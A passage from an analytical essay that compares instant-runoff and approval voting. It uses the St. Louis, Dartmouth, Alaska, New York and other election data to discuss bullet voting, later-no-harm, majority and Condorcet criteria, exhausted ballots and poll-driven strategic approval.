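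In most of the single-office races, then, a majority of voters approved only one candidate, but there is no clear sign of Nagel's spiral. The average number of approvals per voter in the St. Louis mayoral race fell from 1.6 in 2021 to 1.4 in 2025, but the candidates were different, and two elections are too few to establish that voters were retaliating against each other.

### Tactics or only one acceptable candidate

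A ballot with one approval may be tactical, or it may come from someone who likes only one candidate. In March 2021, days after the first St. Louis primary under approval voting, the polling firm Show Me Victories asked voters which it was. Its *City of St. Louis Survey Results* (2021) covered 550 likely voters in the April election. Of those who had voted in the primary, 38 percent said they had approved one mayoral candidate and 52 percent said two.

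| Reason for approving only one | Share |
|---|---|
| It was the only candidate they liked | 67% |
| A second vote would hurt their favorite | 24% |
| A candidate or leader suggested it | 2% |
| Unsure | 7% |

About 9 percent of all primary voters in the poll feared hurting their favorite. Only about 170 people answered the question, so the 24 percent could easily be off by six points. The poll also understated how many people approved only one candidate, since the official totals imply at least 43 percent did. Even so, the poll is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that tactical bullet voting was common enough to matter in a close race but explained only a minority of single approvals.

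Some voters also misunderstood the incentive. Among those who approved two candidates, 10 percent said they did it to improve their favorite's chances. A second approval cannot help a favorite reach the runoff, and at most could give the favorite a weaker opponent there.

According to Electorama's *St. Louis 2025 Mayoral Election*, which lists every combination of marks, 21,318 of the 23,482 ballots that approved only one candidate (91 percent) went to the two leading candidates, Cara Spencer and Tishaura Jones. This pattern fits tactical voting, because supporters of a leading candidate have the most to lose by helping a rival.

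It also fits innocent explanations, because many IRV voters choose only one candidate too. *The "bullet voting" bugaboo*, a page from a site that promotes range voting, reports that about 53 percent of voters in San Francisco's 2007 mayoral election ranked only one candidate. Nearly nine in ten of those ballots were for Gavin Newsom, who was far ahead. Because IRV satisfies later-no-harm, a second choice could not have hurt Newsom, but his supporters had little reason to add one, since the count would never have reached it.

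*The "bullet voting" bugaboo* goes further and argues that bullet voting is more common under IRV than under approval voting. It mainly compares San Francisco with a 2002 French study in which 11 percent of participants approved only one of 16 presidential candidates. But the French ballots elected nobody, so participants risked nothing by approving several. Single approvals were far more common in the recent St. Louis elections, where the votes counted.

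The 2025 ballots also show that second approvals kept no one out of the St. Louis runoff. Michael Butler finished third with 8,701 approvals, behind Tishaura Jones with 11,612. If all 2,338 people who approved both had left Tishaura Jones off, she would still have led Butler by 9,274 to 8,701. Spencer was much further ahead, and Andrew Jones, in fourth place, was too far behind for his supporters' other approvals to matter.

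### The disputed record at Dartmouth

Both sides of this debate cite Dartmouth College, whose alumni used approval voting to nominate trustees from 1990 to 2007. In the last of these elections, Stephen Smith, who qualified by petition, ran against three candidates nominated by the Alumni Council. *The "bullet voting" bugaboo* reports that Smith won with 9,984 approvals on 18,186 ballots and that all four candidates together received 32,941 approvals. The share of voters who approved only one candidate could have been anywhere from 19 to 59.5 percent.

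FairVote's *Dartmouth alumni oust approval voting 82% to 18%* asserts that some people voted tactically and that some were better at it than others. The vote totals don't show whether this is true. They are consistent with all of Smith's supporters marking only Smith, in which case the other 8,202 voters approved an average of 2.8 of the three nominees. Smith's supporters may then simply have wanted none of the nominees. Robert Norman, an emeritus mathematician at the college, told The Dartmouth in *Electoral dynamics may affect trustee race outcome* (2007) that much of the voting seemed to be for the petition label rather than the candidate.

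Mathias, the association's president, and Daukas, the Alumni Council's president, gave other reasons for dropping the method and did not mention bullet voting. They said that alumni found the method confusing and inconsistent with "one person, one vote", that some winners lacked a majority, and that nominating three candidates split the vote.

Vote splitting cannot explain the 2007 result by itself. Only 8,202 people did not approve Smith, so Smith would have won even if all of them had approved the same nominee. A nominee could have beaten Smith only with approvals from some of Smith's own voters. In 2009 the alumni accepted the change by 10,375 votes to 2,293, according to Dartmouth Alumni, but the amendment also reduced the number of nominees, so the vote was not only about approval voting.

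The student elections, which people often confuse with the alumni ones, provide better evidence of voters approving only one candidate. Dennis, in *The Troubling Record of Approval Voting at Dartmouth*, calculated that between 78 and 98 percent of students did so in the presidential elections he examined from 2011 to 2016. In 2012 Suril Kantaria won with 712 approvals, against 705 for Erin Klein and 701 for a third candidate. If at least eight of Klein's supporters also approved Kantaria as their second choice, Klein lost because of those extra approvals. Dennis had only totals, so nobody can tell whether this happened, but a race that close gives voters a good reason to worry about it.

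### Whether the protection is worth having

FairVote lists later-no-harm second among the criteria it considers most important to American voters, after resistance to spoilers. It argues that people will rank their choices honestly only if doing so cannot hurt their favorite. The San Francisco ballots show that many people leave lower choices blank even with that protection, but those who want to rank a second choice can do so without hurting their first.

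Others dislike the criterion itself. Woodall reports that the philosopher Michael Dummett called it "quite unreasonable" and that an anonymous referee called it "unpalatable". Woodall was willing to give up the criterion, and in 1996 recommended DAC over IRV for elections counted by computer. In one of his examples, 11 voters rank A then B, 7 rank only B, and 12 rank only C. IRV eliminates B and elects C, while DAC elects B, whom 18 of the 30 voters listed. But if the seven voters who ranked only B add C as a second choice, DAC elects C instead.

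The main objection to later-no-harm is that it blocks compromise, because voters cannot settle on a candidate most of them accept if their second choices count only after their favorites have lost. Woodall proved that no method can satisfy later-no-harm and also always elect a candidate who would beat every rival head-to-head. A method guaranteed to elect candidates like Begich must therefore let second choices hurt first choices.

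In FairVote's example, B wins with approval from all 100 voters, although nobody likes B best and B has avoided taking positions. People who want a broadly accepted winner would prefer B to A, whom 40 voters hate, while people who think a majority should get its favorite would object that B won by being vague.

Approving a second choice, B, can harm an approval voter only by making B win instead of the voter's favorite. If the voter leaves B off the ballot, their last choice may win.

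## Majority criteria and ballots that run out of choices

In FairVote's later-no-harm example, approval voting elected B although 60 of the 100 voters liked A best. That violates the majority criterion, which requires a candidate to win if more than half the voters rank that candidate first. Mutual majority, one of the four criteria in Woodall's theorem, requires the winner to come from a group of candidates if more than half the voters prefer every member of that group to everyone outside it. The group can have just one member, so any method that passes mutual majority also passes the majority criterion. Woodall called mutual majority "by far and away the most important" of the three general properties he compared in 1996.

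### Why IRV passes both

A candidate with more than half of the first choices wins an IRV election in the first round, so IRV passes the majority criterion. Woodall's example with 100 voters shows how it passes mutual majority:

| Voters | 30 | 25 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st choice | A | B | C |
| 2nd choice | B | A | none |

Fifty-five voters prefer both A and B to C. Plurality elects C anyway, because those voters split their first choices. IRV eliminates B, and A beats C by 55 to 45.

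The argument works for a group of any size. As long as one member of the majority's group remains in the race, every ballot from the majority counts for some member. Candidates outside the group share the other ballots, which are fewer than half, so none of them can win at this stage. If only one member remains, that candidate holds all of the majority's ballots and wins, so IRV can never eliminate the whole group.

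This proof assumes that voters rank the whole group, but some cities limit how many candidates a voter may rank. Suppose a city allows two rankings, and 55 of 100 voters prefer A, B, C and D to E. Thirty of them rank only A and B, and the other 25 rank only C and D. None of the four can collect more than 30 votes, so E wins with 45. IRV still passes a test based only on the ballots, because no ballot ranks all four above E, but the limit kept the majority from electing one of the candidates it preferred.

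### How approval voting can pass over a majority's favorite

Suppose 51 voters prefer A to B but approve both, while 49 approve only B. B wins by 100 to 51, so approval voting fails the majority criterion when it is applied to voters' preferences. Approval voting passes when the criterion is applied to ballots, because if more than half the voters approve only A, every rival is approved by less than half.

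With two candidates, voters have no reason to approve both, since that adds one vote to each. The example becomes realistic when A's supporters also want to keep a third candidate from winning, as in FairVote's version.

As in FairVote's example, B's defenders can say that everyone accepts B, and A's can reply that most voters preferred A. Which view is more persuasive depends on why the 51 voters marked B, which an approval ballot doesn't show. If they liked B almost as much as A, they lost little. If they marked B only to stop someone worse, they helped defeat their favorite to block a candidate who may never have had a chance.

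The failure disappears if the majority approves only its favorite, because A then wins by 51 to 49. Each A supporter who leaves off B lowers B's total by one, so A needs at least 50 of the 51 to do so. A larger majority needs fewer of its members to leave off B. If A had 70 supporters, 31 would be enough.

A majority can also lose if its members approve only their favorites. If everyone in Woodall's example does so, C wins with 45 approvals, and approval voting fails mutual majority. To prevent this, at least 16 of B's 25 supporters must also approve A, or at least 21 of A's 30 must also approve B. A majority that agrees on one favorite should therefore approve only that candidate, while a majority split between two should approve both. Voters may not know before the election which situation they are in, but under IRV they don't need to, provided they rank both candidates.

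### What an IRV winner has a majority of

Campaigners for IRV often claim that its winners always have majority support. After Washington, DC, first used the method in June 2026, FairVote's *Results from the first ranked choice voting election in Washington, DC* said that the District's elections "now deliver majority winners". This claim is broader than the majority criterion, which applies only when a majority of voters already agrees on a favorite.

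IRV guarantees the winner a majority of the ballots that still rank a remaining candidate. This guarantee is weak, because once two candidates remain, one of them must have more than half of those ballots unless they tie. In Alaska's August 2022 election, Peltola had 51.5 percent of those ballots but 48.4 percent of all 188,582, as Clelland notes. She was 3,026 votes short of a majority of all ballots.

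McCune and Naber (2026), in *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections*, note that one more round would have given Peltola that majority. With Palin eliminated, every ballot that ranked Peltola anywhere would have counted for her. A fuller ballot table by McCune and Graham-Squire in the magazine ProMarket shows a total of 114,086, or 60 percent. But 19,150 of those ballots ranked Peltola last, so the larger figure is a poor measure of how many voters supported her.

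### How often winners fall short of half

Graham-Squire and McCune found that 95 of the 182 winners in their database, or 52 percent, finished with less than half of all ballots. This was by far the most common of the failures they looked for. Adding the 100 or more races that ended with a first-round majority would lower the rate to about a third.

In McCune and Graham-Squire's count, 87 of the 182 winners reached half of all ballots. This suggests that if nobody has a majority at first, the chances that someone eventually will are nearly even, although they wrote in ProMarket that "it is very likely that no candidate ever will".

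Newer results vary widely. The table compares the last two candidates in each race, and "all ballots" means those with a valid first-round vote.

| Election | Winner | Share of ballots still counting | Share of all ballots | Exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York mayoral primary 2021 | Adams | 50.4% | 42.9% | 14.9% |
| Alaska US House, August 2022 | Peltola | 51.5% | 48.4% | 6.0% |
| New York mayoral primary 2025 | Mamdani | 56.4% | 53.5% | 5.2% |
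| Minneapolis mayor 2025 | Frey | 53.0% | 50.0% | 5.6% |
| Minneapolis Ward 5 2025 | Warren | 58.6% | 48.4% | 17.4% |
| Washington, DC, at-large primary 2026 | Owolewa | 63.8% | 51.1% | 19.8% |

The 2025 New York figures come from the Board of Elections in the City of New York's *Official Ranked Choice Rounds* (2025), and the Ward 5 figures from the City of Minneapolis's *2025 Ward 5 RCV Tabulation Summary* (2025).

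If a winner has a share *a* of the ballots still counting and a share *e* of all ballots is exhausted, the winner's share of all ballots is *a*(1 − *e*). When 15 percent are exhausted, a winner needs almost 59 percent of the rest to reach half of all ballots. Whether a winner has a majority of all ballots therefore depends on the winner's margin as well as the number of exhausted ballots. Owolewa won by enough to have one despite many exhausted ballots, while Peltola won narrowly and fell short even though few were exhausted.

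New York's exhaustion rate fell by about two thirds between the 2021 and 2025 mayoral primaries, mainly because the 2025 race had two dominant candidates. In 2021 only half of the voters ranked either finalist, Eric Adams or Kathryn Garcia, first. In 2025 about 80 percent ranked Zohran Mamdani or Andrew Cuomo first. A ballot runs out only when every candidate ranked on it has been eliminated. According to FairVote's *New York City cast vote record* (2025), 45 percent of Cuomo's supporters ranked nobody else, but their ballots could not run out because Cuomo reached the final round.

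The published share also depends on when the count stops. Washington's elections board stopped its at-large count with three candidates left, when Oye Owolewa passed half of the ballots still in the count. Owolewa then had 59,189 votes, or 45.6 percent of all ballots. RCVis' *Washington DC At-Large Council* (2026) shows the count continuing to two candidates, which raises Owolewa's total to 66,360, a majority of all ballots. An official result can therefore understate how many voters preferred the winner to the runner-up.

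Minneapolis avoids part of the confusion by setting its threshold at half of all votes cast. According to the City of Minneapolis' *2025 Mayor RCV Tabulation Summary* (2025), Jacob Frey needed 73,679 votes and received 73,723. Smart Politics, a University of Minnesota site, reports that the winners of the three previous mayoral elections fell short of half, with 48.95 percent in 2013, 44.69 percent in 2017 and 49.08 percent in 2021.

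FairVote's best defense is to compare how the same voters would have fared under another method. Under plurality, everyone who votes for a minor candidate has no say between the leading two. In New York's 2025 primary, IRV gave 159,619 such voters a say and left 55,332 without one. Separate runoff elections let everyone vote again, but many people don't return. FairVote's *With ranked choice voting, 17% more votes make a difference* reports that in 53 percent of runoffs the winner received fewer votes than in the first round.

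That is a good argument for IRV over plurality, but it does not make the majority claim true. FairVote also reports an exhaustion rate of 6 percent across more than 400 races since 2004. Roughly half of those races ended in the first round, before any ballot could run out, so the rate in the races that went further is probably 11 or 12 percent.

### How much ranking limits matter

Ballots run out either because voters stop ranking or because the rules make them stop. Graham-Squire and McCune separated the races in which a limit prevented voters from giving a complete ranking from those in which it did not:

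| Could voters rank everyone? | Races | Winner below half of all ballots | Average share of those winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 72 | 57 (79%) | 43.9% |
| Yes | 110 | 38 (35%) | 47.7% |

The lowest winning share was 24.3 percent, in the 2010 race for San Francisco's District 10 supervisor. Voters could rank three candidates, and FairVote's *Understanding the RCV Election Results in District 10* (2010) notes that 21 were running. The first-round leader had barely 12 percent. Where voters could rank every candidate, no winner finished below 42.2 percent.

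The table probably overstates the effect of ranking limits, because they restrict voters only when there are many candidates. In crowded races, first choices are more spread out and voters have more names to learn, so some ballots would run out of choices even without limits. In Alaska's 2022 elections, voters chose among at most four candidates and could rank them all, yet six of the 13 winners in the database fell short of half.

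Limits on how many candidates voters can rank rarely seem to change who wins. Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*, recounted 1,171 elections with different limits and found that a limit of three or more seldom affected the winner. This test can only shorten the rankings voters actually gave, so it cannot recover the fourth choice of someone who was allowed three.

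Graham-Squire and McCune know of no mathematical reason to limit how many candidates voters can rank, though they say there may be political reasons. The counting rule doesn't require a limit, and removing it would let more voters keep their ballots in the count.

### Whether the missing choices would have changed the winner

Exhausted ballots matter most if their missing rankings would have changed the winner. In Alaska, Peltola beat Palin by 5,240 votes, while 11,290 Begich ballots were exhausted. Palin would have won if at least 8,266 of those voters, or 73 percent, had ranked her second and the rest had ranked Peltola second. Of the Begich voters who gave a second choice, 64 percent chose Palin. If the rest had split the same way, Peltola would still have won by about 2,200 votes.

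*Simpler Than You Think* (2026) applies this kind of test to 110 contests from New York in 2021 and from Alaska and Portland, Oregon, in 2024. It fills in exhausted ballots under several models, some of which copy the preferences of voters with the same first choice. In three contests, the completed ballots would probably have elected a different candidate. One was the 2021 New York mayoral primary, which Adams won by 7,197 votes after 140,202 ballots ran out of choices. Garcia would have needed just under 53 percent of those ballots to win.

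The New York result depends on how the missing choices are modeled. Garcia usually wins if they follow the choices of voters with the same favorite, but almost never if they follow those of the electorate as a whole. The first model is more plausible, since a voter's favorite is some evidence of their other preferences. Even so, voters who left both finalists off their ballots may differ from those who ranked one, and some may have had no preference between the two. The result was the same when the completed ballots also had to obey New York's limit of five rankings, so that limit was not the cause.

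### Why no method can supply a missing majority

No candidate in Alaska's election had the support of a majority of all voters against each rival. Peltola was ranked above Palin on 48.4 percent of all ballots. Begich would have beaten Peltola head-to-head, but with only 46.6 percent of all ballots, because many voters, including those who ranked only Palin, ranked neither of them. Electing Begich would therefore still have left the winner without a majority of all voters against every rival.

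Graham-Squire and McCune argue that if enough voters care about only one or two candidates, no method can find a majority winner. A law requiring complete rankings would produce a nominal majority, since every valid ballot would then count for one of the last two candidates, but some of those votes would come from people who knew nothing about either finalist or disliked both. IRV already counts every preference between the finalists that voters express, so if neither finalist has a majority of all voters, the fault lies in promising one, not in the counting.

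### What an approval winner's share means

Approval ballots never run out of choices, so officials can report every candidate's share with all ballots as the only denominator. That share is the percentage of voters who marked the candidate, but it does not show how many preferred the winner to the runner-up. Several candidates can also have more than half at once. Brams and Fishburn estimated that all three candidates in New York's 1970 Senate race would have been approved by more than half of voters.

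The share also depends heavily on how willing voters are to approve a second choice. Under Clelland's assumptions, Begich's share in Alaska could have been anywhere from 28.5 to 71.7 percent. A low share doesn't prove that most voters found a candidate unacceptable, because some may have withheld approval to protect their favorite.

Approval voting doesn't guarantee its winner support from more than half of voters either. If the same proportion of every group in Alaska had approved its second choice, the winner would have reached half of all ballots only if that proportion was at least about 50 percent, or 1.35 approvals per ballot. According to Clelland, the 2021 St. Louis primaries with exactly three candidates averaged 1.1 or 1.2. At those rates, Peltola would have won with approval from about 42 or 43 percent of voters, below the 48.4 percent of all ballots she received under IRV.

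## The Condorcet criterion and the elimination of centrist candidates

In Alaska, Begich would have beaten both Peltola and Palin head-to-head, though he lacked a majority of all voters against Peltola. The Condorcet winner criterion requires a method to elect any candidate who would beat every rival one against one, known as the Condorcet winner. The Condorcet loser criterion requires that a method never elect a candidate who would lose to every rival one against one, known as the Condorcet loser. IRV can pass over a Condorcet winner but can never elect a Condorcet loser. Approval voting can pass over a Condorcet winner and can also elect a Condorcet loser, if the criteria are applied to voters' underlying preferences.

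### Alaska's head-to-head results

Anyone with the cast vote record can work out a head-to-head result by counting each ballot for whichever of the two candidates it ranks higher. Clelland did this for all three pairs in the August 2022 election:

| Contest | Result | Winner's share | Ballots ranking neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begich against Palin | Begich 101,217, Palin 63,618 | 61.4% | 23,747 |
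| Begich against Peltola | Begich 87,859, Peltola 79,451 | 52.5% | 21,272 |
| Peltola against Palin | Peltola 91,266, Palin 86,026 | 51.5% | 11,290 |

Begich was the Condorcet winner and Palin the Condorcet loser. Begich's large margin over Palin came from 47,407 voters who ranked Peltola first and him second, but IRV never counted those second choices. Peltola won because her opponent in the final round was Palin, the only candidate she could beat head-to-head.

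### How a center squeeze happens

Theorists call this pattern a center squeeze. In a simple example, voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 on the left to 100 on the right, and each prefers the nearest candidate. The candidates are Left at 30, Center at 50 and Right at 75. Voters below 40 therefore prefer Left, those above 62.5 prefer Right, and those in between prefer Center.

| Contest | Left | Center | Right |
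|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 40% | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| Center against Left | 40% | 60% | |
| Center against Right | | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Left against Right | 52.5% | | 47.5% |

Center would easily beat either rival head-to-head, because the other rival's supporters prefer Center. But IRV eliminates Center first, and Left wins.

In this model, Center's share of first choices is always half the distance between the two rivals, so Center can't raise it by moving between them, and it falls as the rivals move inward. If Left moved from 30 to 40, Center's share would fall to 17.5 percent. With Center at 50 and the rivals equally far from it, Center avoids last place only if they stand below about 17 and above about 83. Real voters are not spread evenly, and a polarized electorate has fewer people in the middle, which shrinks Center's share further.

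Alaska's ballots fit well with Begich standing between Peltola and Palin. If he did, nobody should have ranked him last, and only 8,297 of the 132,273 voters who ranked all three (6 percent) did so. The other 56,309 voters ranked only one candidate, so their ballots can't confirm that order.

With three candidates, IRV fails to elect a Condorcet winner exactly when that candidate has the fewest first-choice votes. This is because, as McCune and Wilson point out, a Condorcet winner who reaches the final round wins it.

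### How approval voting can elect a Condorcet loser

A Condorcet loser who reaches IRV's final round loses it, as Palin did. Approval voting has no such safeguard. Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, give an example with seven voters:

| Voters | 3 | 2 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st choice | A | B | C |
| 2nd choice | B | C | B |
| 3rd choice | C | A | A |

A would lose head-to-head to B by four votes to three, and to C by the same margin. But if everyone approves only their favorite, A wins with three approvals to two for each rival, because the majority has split its votes, as it could under plurality. If C's two supporters also approve B, B wins with four approvals.

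Brams and Sanver also showed that a candidate A cannot win under approval voting, wherever voters set their cutoffs, if the voters who rank some rival first and A last outnumber all those who prefer A to that rival. The first group will always approve the rival and never A, and those who prefer A are too few to make up the difference.

In Alaska's August 2022 election, 71,154 people ranked Peltola first and Palin last or not at all, while 86,026 preferred Palin to Peltola. Palin, the Condorcet loser, could therefore have won under approval voting, though only with an unlikely pattern of approvals. In the November election, the first group outnumbered the second by 121,362 to 112,471, so no set of sincere approval ballots could have elected her.

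The same test shows that a Condorcet winner can always win under approval voting, depending on which candidates voters approve. More than half the voters prefer that candidate to any given rival, so fewer than half can rank the rival first and the Condorcet winner last. Under IRV, a Condorcet winner with the fewest first choices cannot win unless some voters change their rankings.

### When approval voting does elect the Condorcet winner

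Approval voting always passes both criteria when they are applied to the marks on the ballots. A ballot that approves both candidates A and B, or neither, doesn't favor either one. If A has more approvals than B, then more ballots must approve A but not B than approve B but not A. The approval winner therefore beats every rival head-to-head.

If all voters have dichotomous preferences and approve exactly the candidates they find acceptable, their ballots record their full preferences. Brams and Fishburn proved that the approval winner is then the true Condorcet winner, apart from ties.

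When voters rank candidates more finely, the outcome depends on where they draw the line, and no uniform habit is reliable. Brams and Sanver borrow an example with 17 voters from the economist Hervé Moulin:

| Voters | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st choice | A | B | B | C |
| 2nd choice | B | A | C | A |
| 3rd choice | C | C | A | B |

A is the Condorcet winner, beating B 9 to 8 and C 10 to 7. Under approval voting, B beats A 8 to 6 if everyone approves only their first choice, and 14 to 13 if everyone approves their top two. IRV elects A because C is eliminated and C's three votes move to A.

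Voters who follow the polls can do better. In 2009 Jean-François Laslier proposed what he called the leader rule, which tells a voter to

- approve every candidate the voter prefers to the expected winner;
- approve the expected winner only if the voter prefers that candidate to the expected runner-up.

Suppose a poll of first choices in Moulin's example shows B ahead and A second. A's six supporters approve only A, B's eight approve only B, and C's three approve C and A. A now wins by 9 approvals to 8.

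The rule always produces a sincere ballot. *Heuristic Voting as Ordinal Dominance Strategies* (Lev, Meir and colleagues, 2018) shows why following it is rational for a voter who considers a poll only roughly accurate. Such a voter thinks a tie between the top two candidates is most likely, and so approves only the one they prefer. A tie between the leader and another candidate is less likely but possible, so the voter also approves any other candidate they prefer to the leader. Any different ballot does worse in one of those ties.

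*Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (Kloeckner, 2022) summarizes Laslier's theorem. The theorem assumes a large electorate in which everyone has the same accurate information about the expected result, each voter treats everyone else's ballot as fixed, and a small chance of recording errors keeps any tie possible. Under these assumptions, the leader rule is each voter's best strategy. If there is a Condorcet winner and everyone follows the rule, there is at least one equilibrium (a poll result that stays the same after voters respond to it), and every equilibrium elects the Condorcet winner.

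Suppose a poll predicts that W will win and R will come second, and the vote confirms it. W's total is the number of voters who prefer W to R, and every other candidate's total is the number who prefer that candidate to W. Each voter therefore approves exactly one of W and R, and since W is ahead, fewer than half approve R. No other candidate has a higher total than R, so fewer than half the voters prefer any given rival to W, which makes W the Condorcet winner.

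### What the leader rule would have done in Alaska

Applying the rule to Alaska's ballots shows how much voters must do for the theorem to hold. In the table, everyone starts by approving only their favorite, and each result serves as the next poll. People who ranked only one candidate are assumed to approve only that candidate.

| Poll that voters respond to | Begich | Palin | Peltola | Winner |
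|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poll | 53,810 | 58,973 | 75,799 | Peltola |
| Peltola first, Palin second | 87,859 | 86,026 | 91,266 | Peltola |
| Peltola first, Begich second | 87,859 | 86,026 | 79,451 | Begich |
| Begich first, Palin second | 101,217 | 63,618 | 79,451 | Begich |
| Begich first, Peltola second | 87,859 | 63,618 | 79,451 | Begich |

The last row matches the poll that voters were responding to, so the process stops there with Begich, the Condorcet winner, in first place. One poll would not have been enough, because after seeing that Peltola and Palin led, 15,467 of Begich's supporters would have approved Peltola to stop Palin, and Peltola would have won. Begich wins only after a further poll shows that he has passed Palin.

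### How repeated polls can miss the Condorcet winner

Laslier's theorem describes equilibria but does not guarantee that voters reach one. Kloeckner shows that, ties aside, they always do when there are three candidates, one of them is the Condorcet winner, and every voter has strict preferences. With four candidates, they may go around in circles even when there is a Condorcet winner. His example has 6,131 voters, and A is the Condorcet winner by a narrow margin over each of B, C and D. Everyone follows the leader rule at every poll:

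| Poll that voters respond to | A | B | C | D | New leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B first, A second | 3,111 | 3,020 | 2,009 | 4,027 | D |
| D first, A second | 3,105 | 2,104 | 4,113 | 3,026 | C |
| C first, A second | 3,118 | 4,122 | 3,013 | 2,018 | B |

A comes second in every poll in this cycle. When B leads a poll, everyone who prefers D to B approves D in the next one, and D takes the lead because more people prefer D to B than prefer A to B. C then overtakes D in the same way, and B overtakes C. The winner among these three depends on how many polls there are before the election. More than two thirds of the possible starting polls lead into this cycle.

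Because such a delicate example might be rare, Kloeckner simulated 100,000 six-candidate elections under each of several models. He counted the elections with a Condorcet winner in which some starting poll would lead voters to a cycle or stable result that did not always elect that candidate. He then repeated the test with voters who followed the same rule but never approved anyone below a personal threshold.

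| Model of preferences | Everyone follows the leader rule | Voters refuse candidates below a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random rankings | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| One political dimension | 0.0% | 15% |
| Two dimensions | 0.2% | 7.8% |
| Three dimensions | 0.2% | 6.0% |

The threshold version is probably closer to real behavior. In the 2021 St. Louis poll, two thirds of those who approved only one mayoral candidate said it was the only one they liked, and such voters won't approve a compromise candidate in response to a poll. Their refusal does the most harm when there is a single political dimension, which is also the case where the leader rule works perfectly.

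The percentages don't measure how often the wrong candidate would win, since a troublesome starting poll may never occur. But the problem doesn't require perfect coordination. In a three-candidate example where voters refuse to compromise, Kloeckner found that even when only 85 percent of voters respond to each poll, the winner alternates between the Condorcet winner and a candidate whom most voters like least.

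### Whether many possible winners are a flaw

Donald Saari and Jill Van Newenhizen objected in 1988 that approval voting allows too many outcomes from the same set of voter rankings, a problem they called "indeterminacy". Steven Brams, Peter Fishburn and Samuel Merrill replied that this was "responsiveness", because voters with the same rankings can differ in which candidates they find acceptable.

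Brams and Sanver later developed that reply. A voter who accepts only their first choice and a voter who accepts everyone but their last choice may submit identical rankings, and a ranked method treats them alike. In their view, a winner chosen by acceptability can be better than the Condorcet winner. They also prove that whenever there is a Condorcet winner, some set of sincere approval ballots elects that candidate, and no group of voters can gain by changing its votes. Kloeckner answers that many other methods have this property too, and that a stable result is of little use if voters don't find it.

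The charge of indeterminacy is accurate, as Alaska illustrates, but whether indeterminacy is a defect depends on why voters draw the line for approval where they do. If Begich wins because many of Peltola's supporters find him acceptable, and loses when they don't, the method has responded to a real difference of opinion. In the leader-rule table, however, voters' opinions are the same in every row. The winner changes between Peltola and Begich depending on which poll came out last, which can hardly be called responsiveness to voters' opinions.

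### Clelland's recount, with the threshold corrected

In Clelland's recount of the August election under approval voting, any of the three candidates could have won, but Begich could have gained the most additional votes. If 41,109 of the 47,407 voters who ranked Peltola first and Begich second had approved both, Begich would have won no matter which other voters approved their second choices.

If the same share of every group approves its second choice, Begich overtakes Peltola at about 35 percent, because he had 21,989 fewer first choices than she did but 62,337 more second choices. Clelland's threshold of 1.36 approvals per ballot leaves out voters who ranked only one candidate, and counting them lowers it to about 1.25.

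| Approvals per ballot | Begich | Peltola | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 65,400 | 78,500 | Peltola |
| 1.2 | 77,000 | 81,300 | Peltola |
| 1.3 | 88,600 | 84,000 | Begich |
| 1.4 | 100,300 | 86,700 | Begich |

The correction weakens Clelland's conclusion that Peltola would probably still have won. Clelland based that conclusion on a judgment that voters generally approve few candidates and were unlikely to average 1.36 approvals each. Voters in St. Louis races with exactly three candidates have averaged between 1.1 and 1.3 approvals, so the true threshold lies within the observed range. Peltola is still the more likely winner on those figures, but only slightly.

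The model's assumption that approvals are spread evenly is also doubtful, as Clelland says. Peltola's supporters had the most to lose by approving Begich, because their candidate was ahead, and 58 percent of Begich's second-choice votes came from them. If they had withheld approval, Begich would have needed a higher approval rate among Palin's supporters. The same correction lowers Clelland's threshold for November from 1.76 to about 1.46. That is still well above the St. Louis averages, so the conclusion that Peltola would probably have won that election stands.

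### How often IRV passes over a Condorcet winner

Todd and Volić describe two American elections in which IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner, Alaska's in August 2022 and Burlington's in 2009. Two failures among their 538 elections would be a rate of 0.4 percent. Graham-Squire and McCune found the same two among their 182 races without a first-round majority, a rate of 1.1 percent. The higher rate is the better guide to contested races, because a candidate with a first-round majority is always the Condorcet winner and always wins under IRV.

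Both rates may be slightly low. McCune and Wilson name another American case, a 2021 city council election in Moab, Utah, that filled more than one seat. All 328 Australian elections that Todd and Volić examined had a Condorcet winner. McCune and Wilson identify one Australian election, the 2021 mayoral race in Hunters Hill, in which IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner. They were looking for unusually weak winners rather than for every Condorcet failure, so there may be others.

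Even if the true rates are several times higher, IRV almost always elects the Condorcet winner in practice, partly because most races have a clear favorite whom nearly any method would elect. A center squeeze needs three strong candidates, including one whom supporters of the other two would accept.

### Moderate winners and weak winners

A center squeeze should also push IRV's winners away from the political center. In *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans. They placed each state's voters on a line one unit long by how liberal or conservative they said they were. In one version, they moved most self-described moderates toward the party they leaned to, which produced two opposed camps. They drew candidates at random from the voters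 and simulated 100,000 elections per state. The table gives the average distance between the winner and the median voter in four-candidate elections with two camps.

| Assumptions about voters | IRV | Condorcet method | IRV winner farther by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes, ranks everyone and knows where candidates stand | 0.142 | 0.101 | 40.6% |
| Voters leave off candidates far from their own views | 0.148 | 0.144 | 2.8% |
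| Voters also abstain and misjudge candidates' positions | 0.183 | 0.173 | 5.8% |

The gap closes mainly because the Condorcet method gets worse. A conservative voter who ranks only the conservative candidate gives the centrist no help against the liberal, so centrists lose head-to-head contests they would otherwise win. This nearly happened in Alaska, where Palin urged her supporters to rank only her and 36 percent of them did. If about 8,400 more had left Begich off their ballots, Peltola, who won under IRV, would also have been the Condorcet winner.

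The result depends on which voters leave rankings blank, because the gap narrowed less when the researchers shortened ballots at random. In one set of Michigan simulations, IRV and the Condorcet method elected different candidates about 35 percent of the time, even though their winners were, on average, about equally close to the median voter.

McCune and Wilson asked instead how often IRV elects the weakest of three candidates. One of their measures is the total distance between a candidate and all the voters, which they can compute only in simulations:

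| Where voters stand | Everyone ranks all three | About 35% rank only one |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster on a line | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Two equal camps on a line | 0.7% | 9.8% |
| Two equal camps on each of two issues | 2.7% | 21.2% |

These failures usually occur with a center squeeze in a polarized electorate. The highest figure is alarming but not specific to IRV, since a Condorcet method elected the most distant candidate about as often when there were many short ballots.

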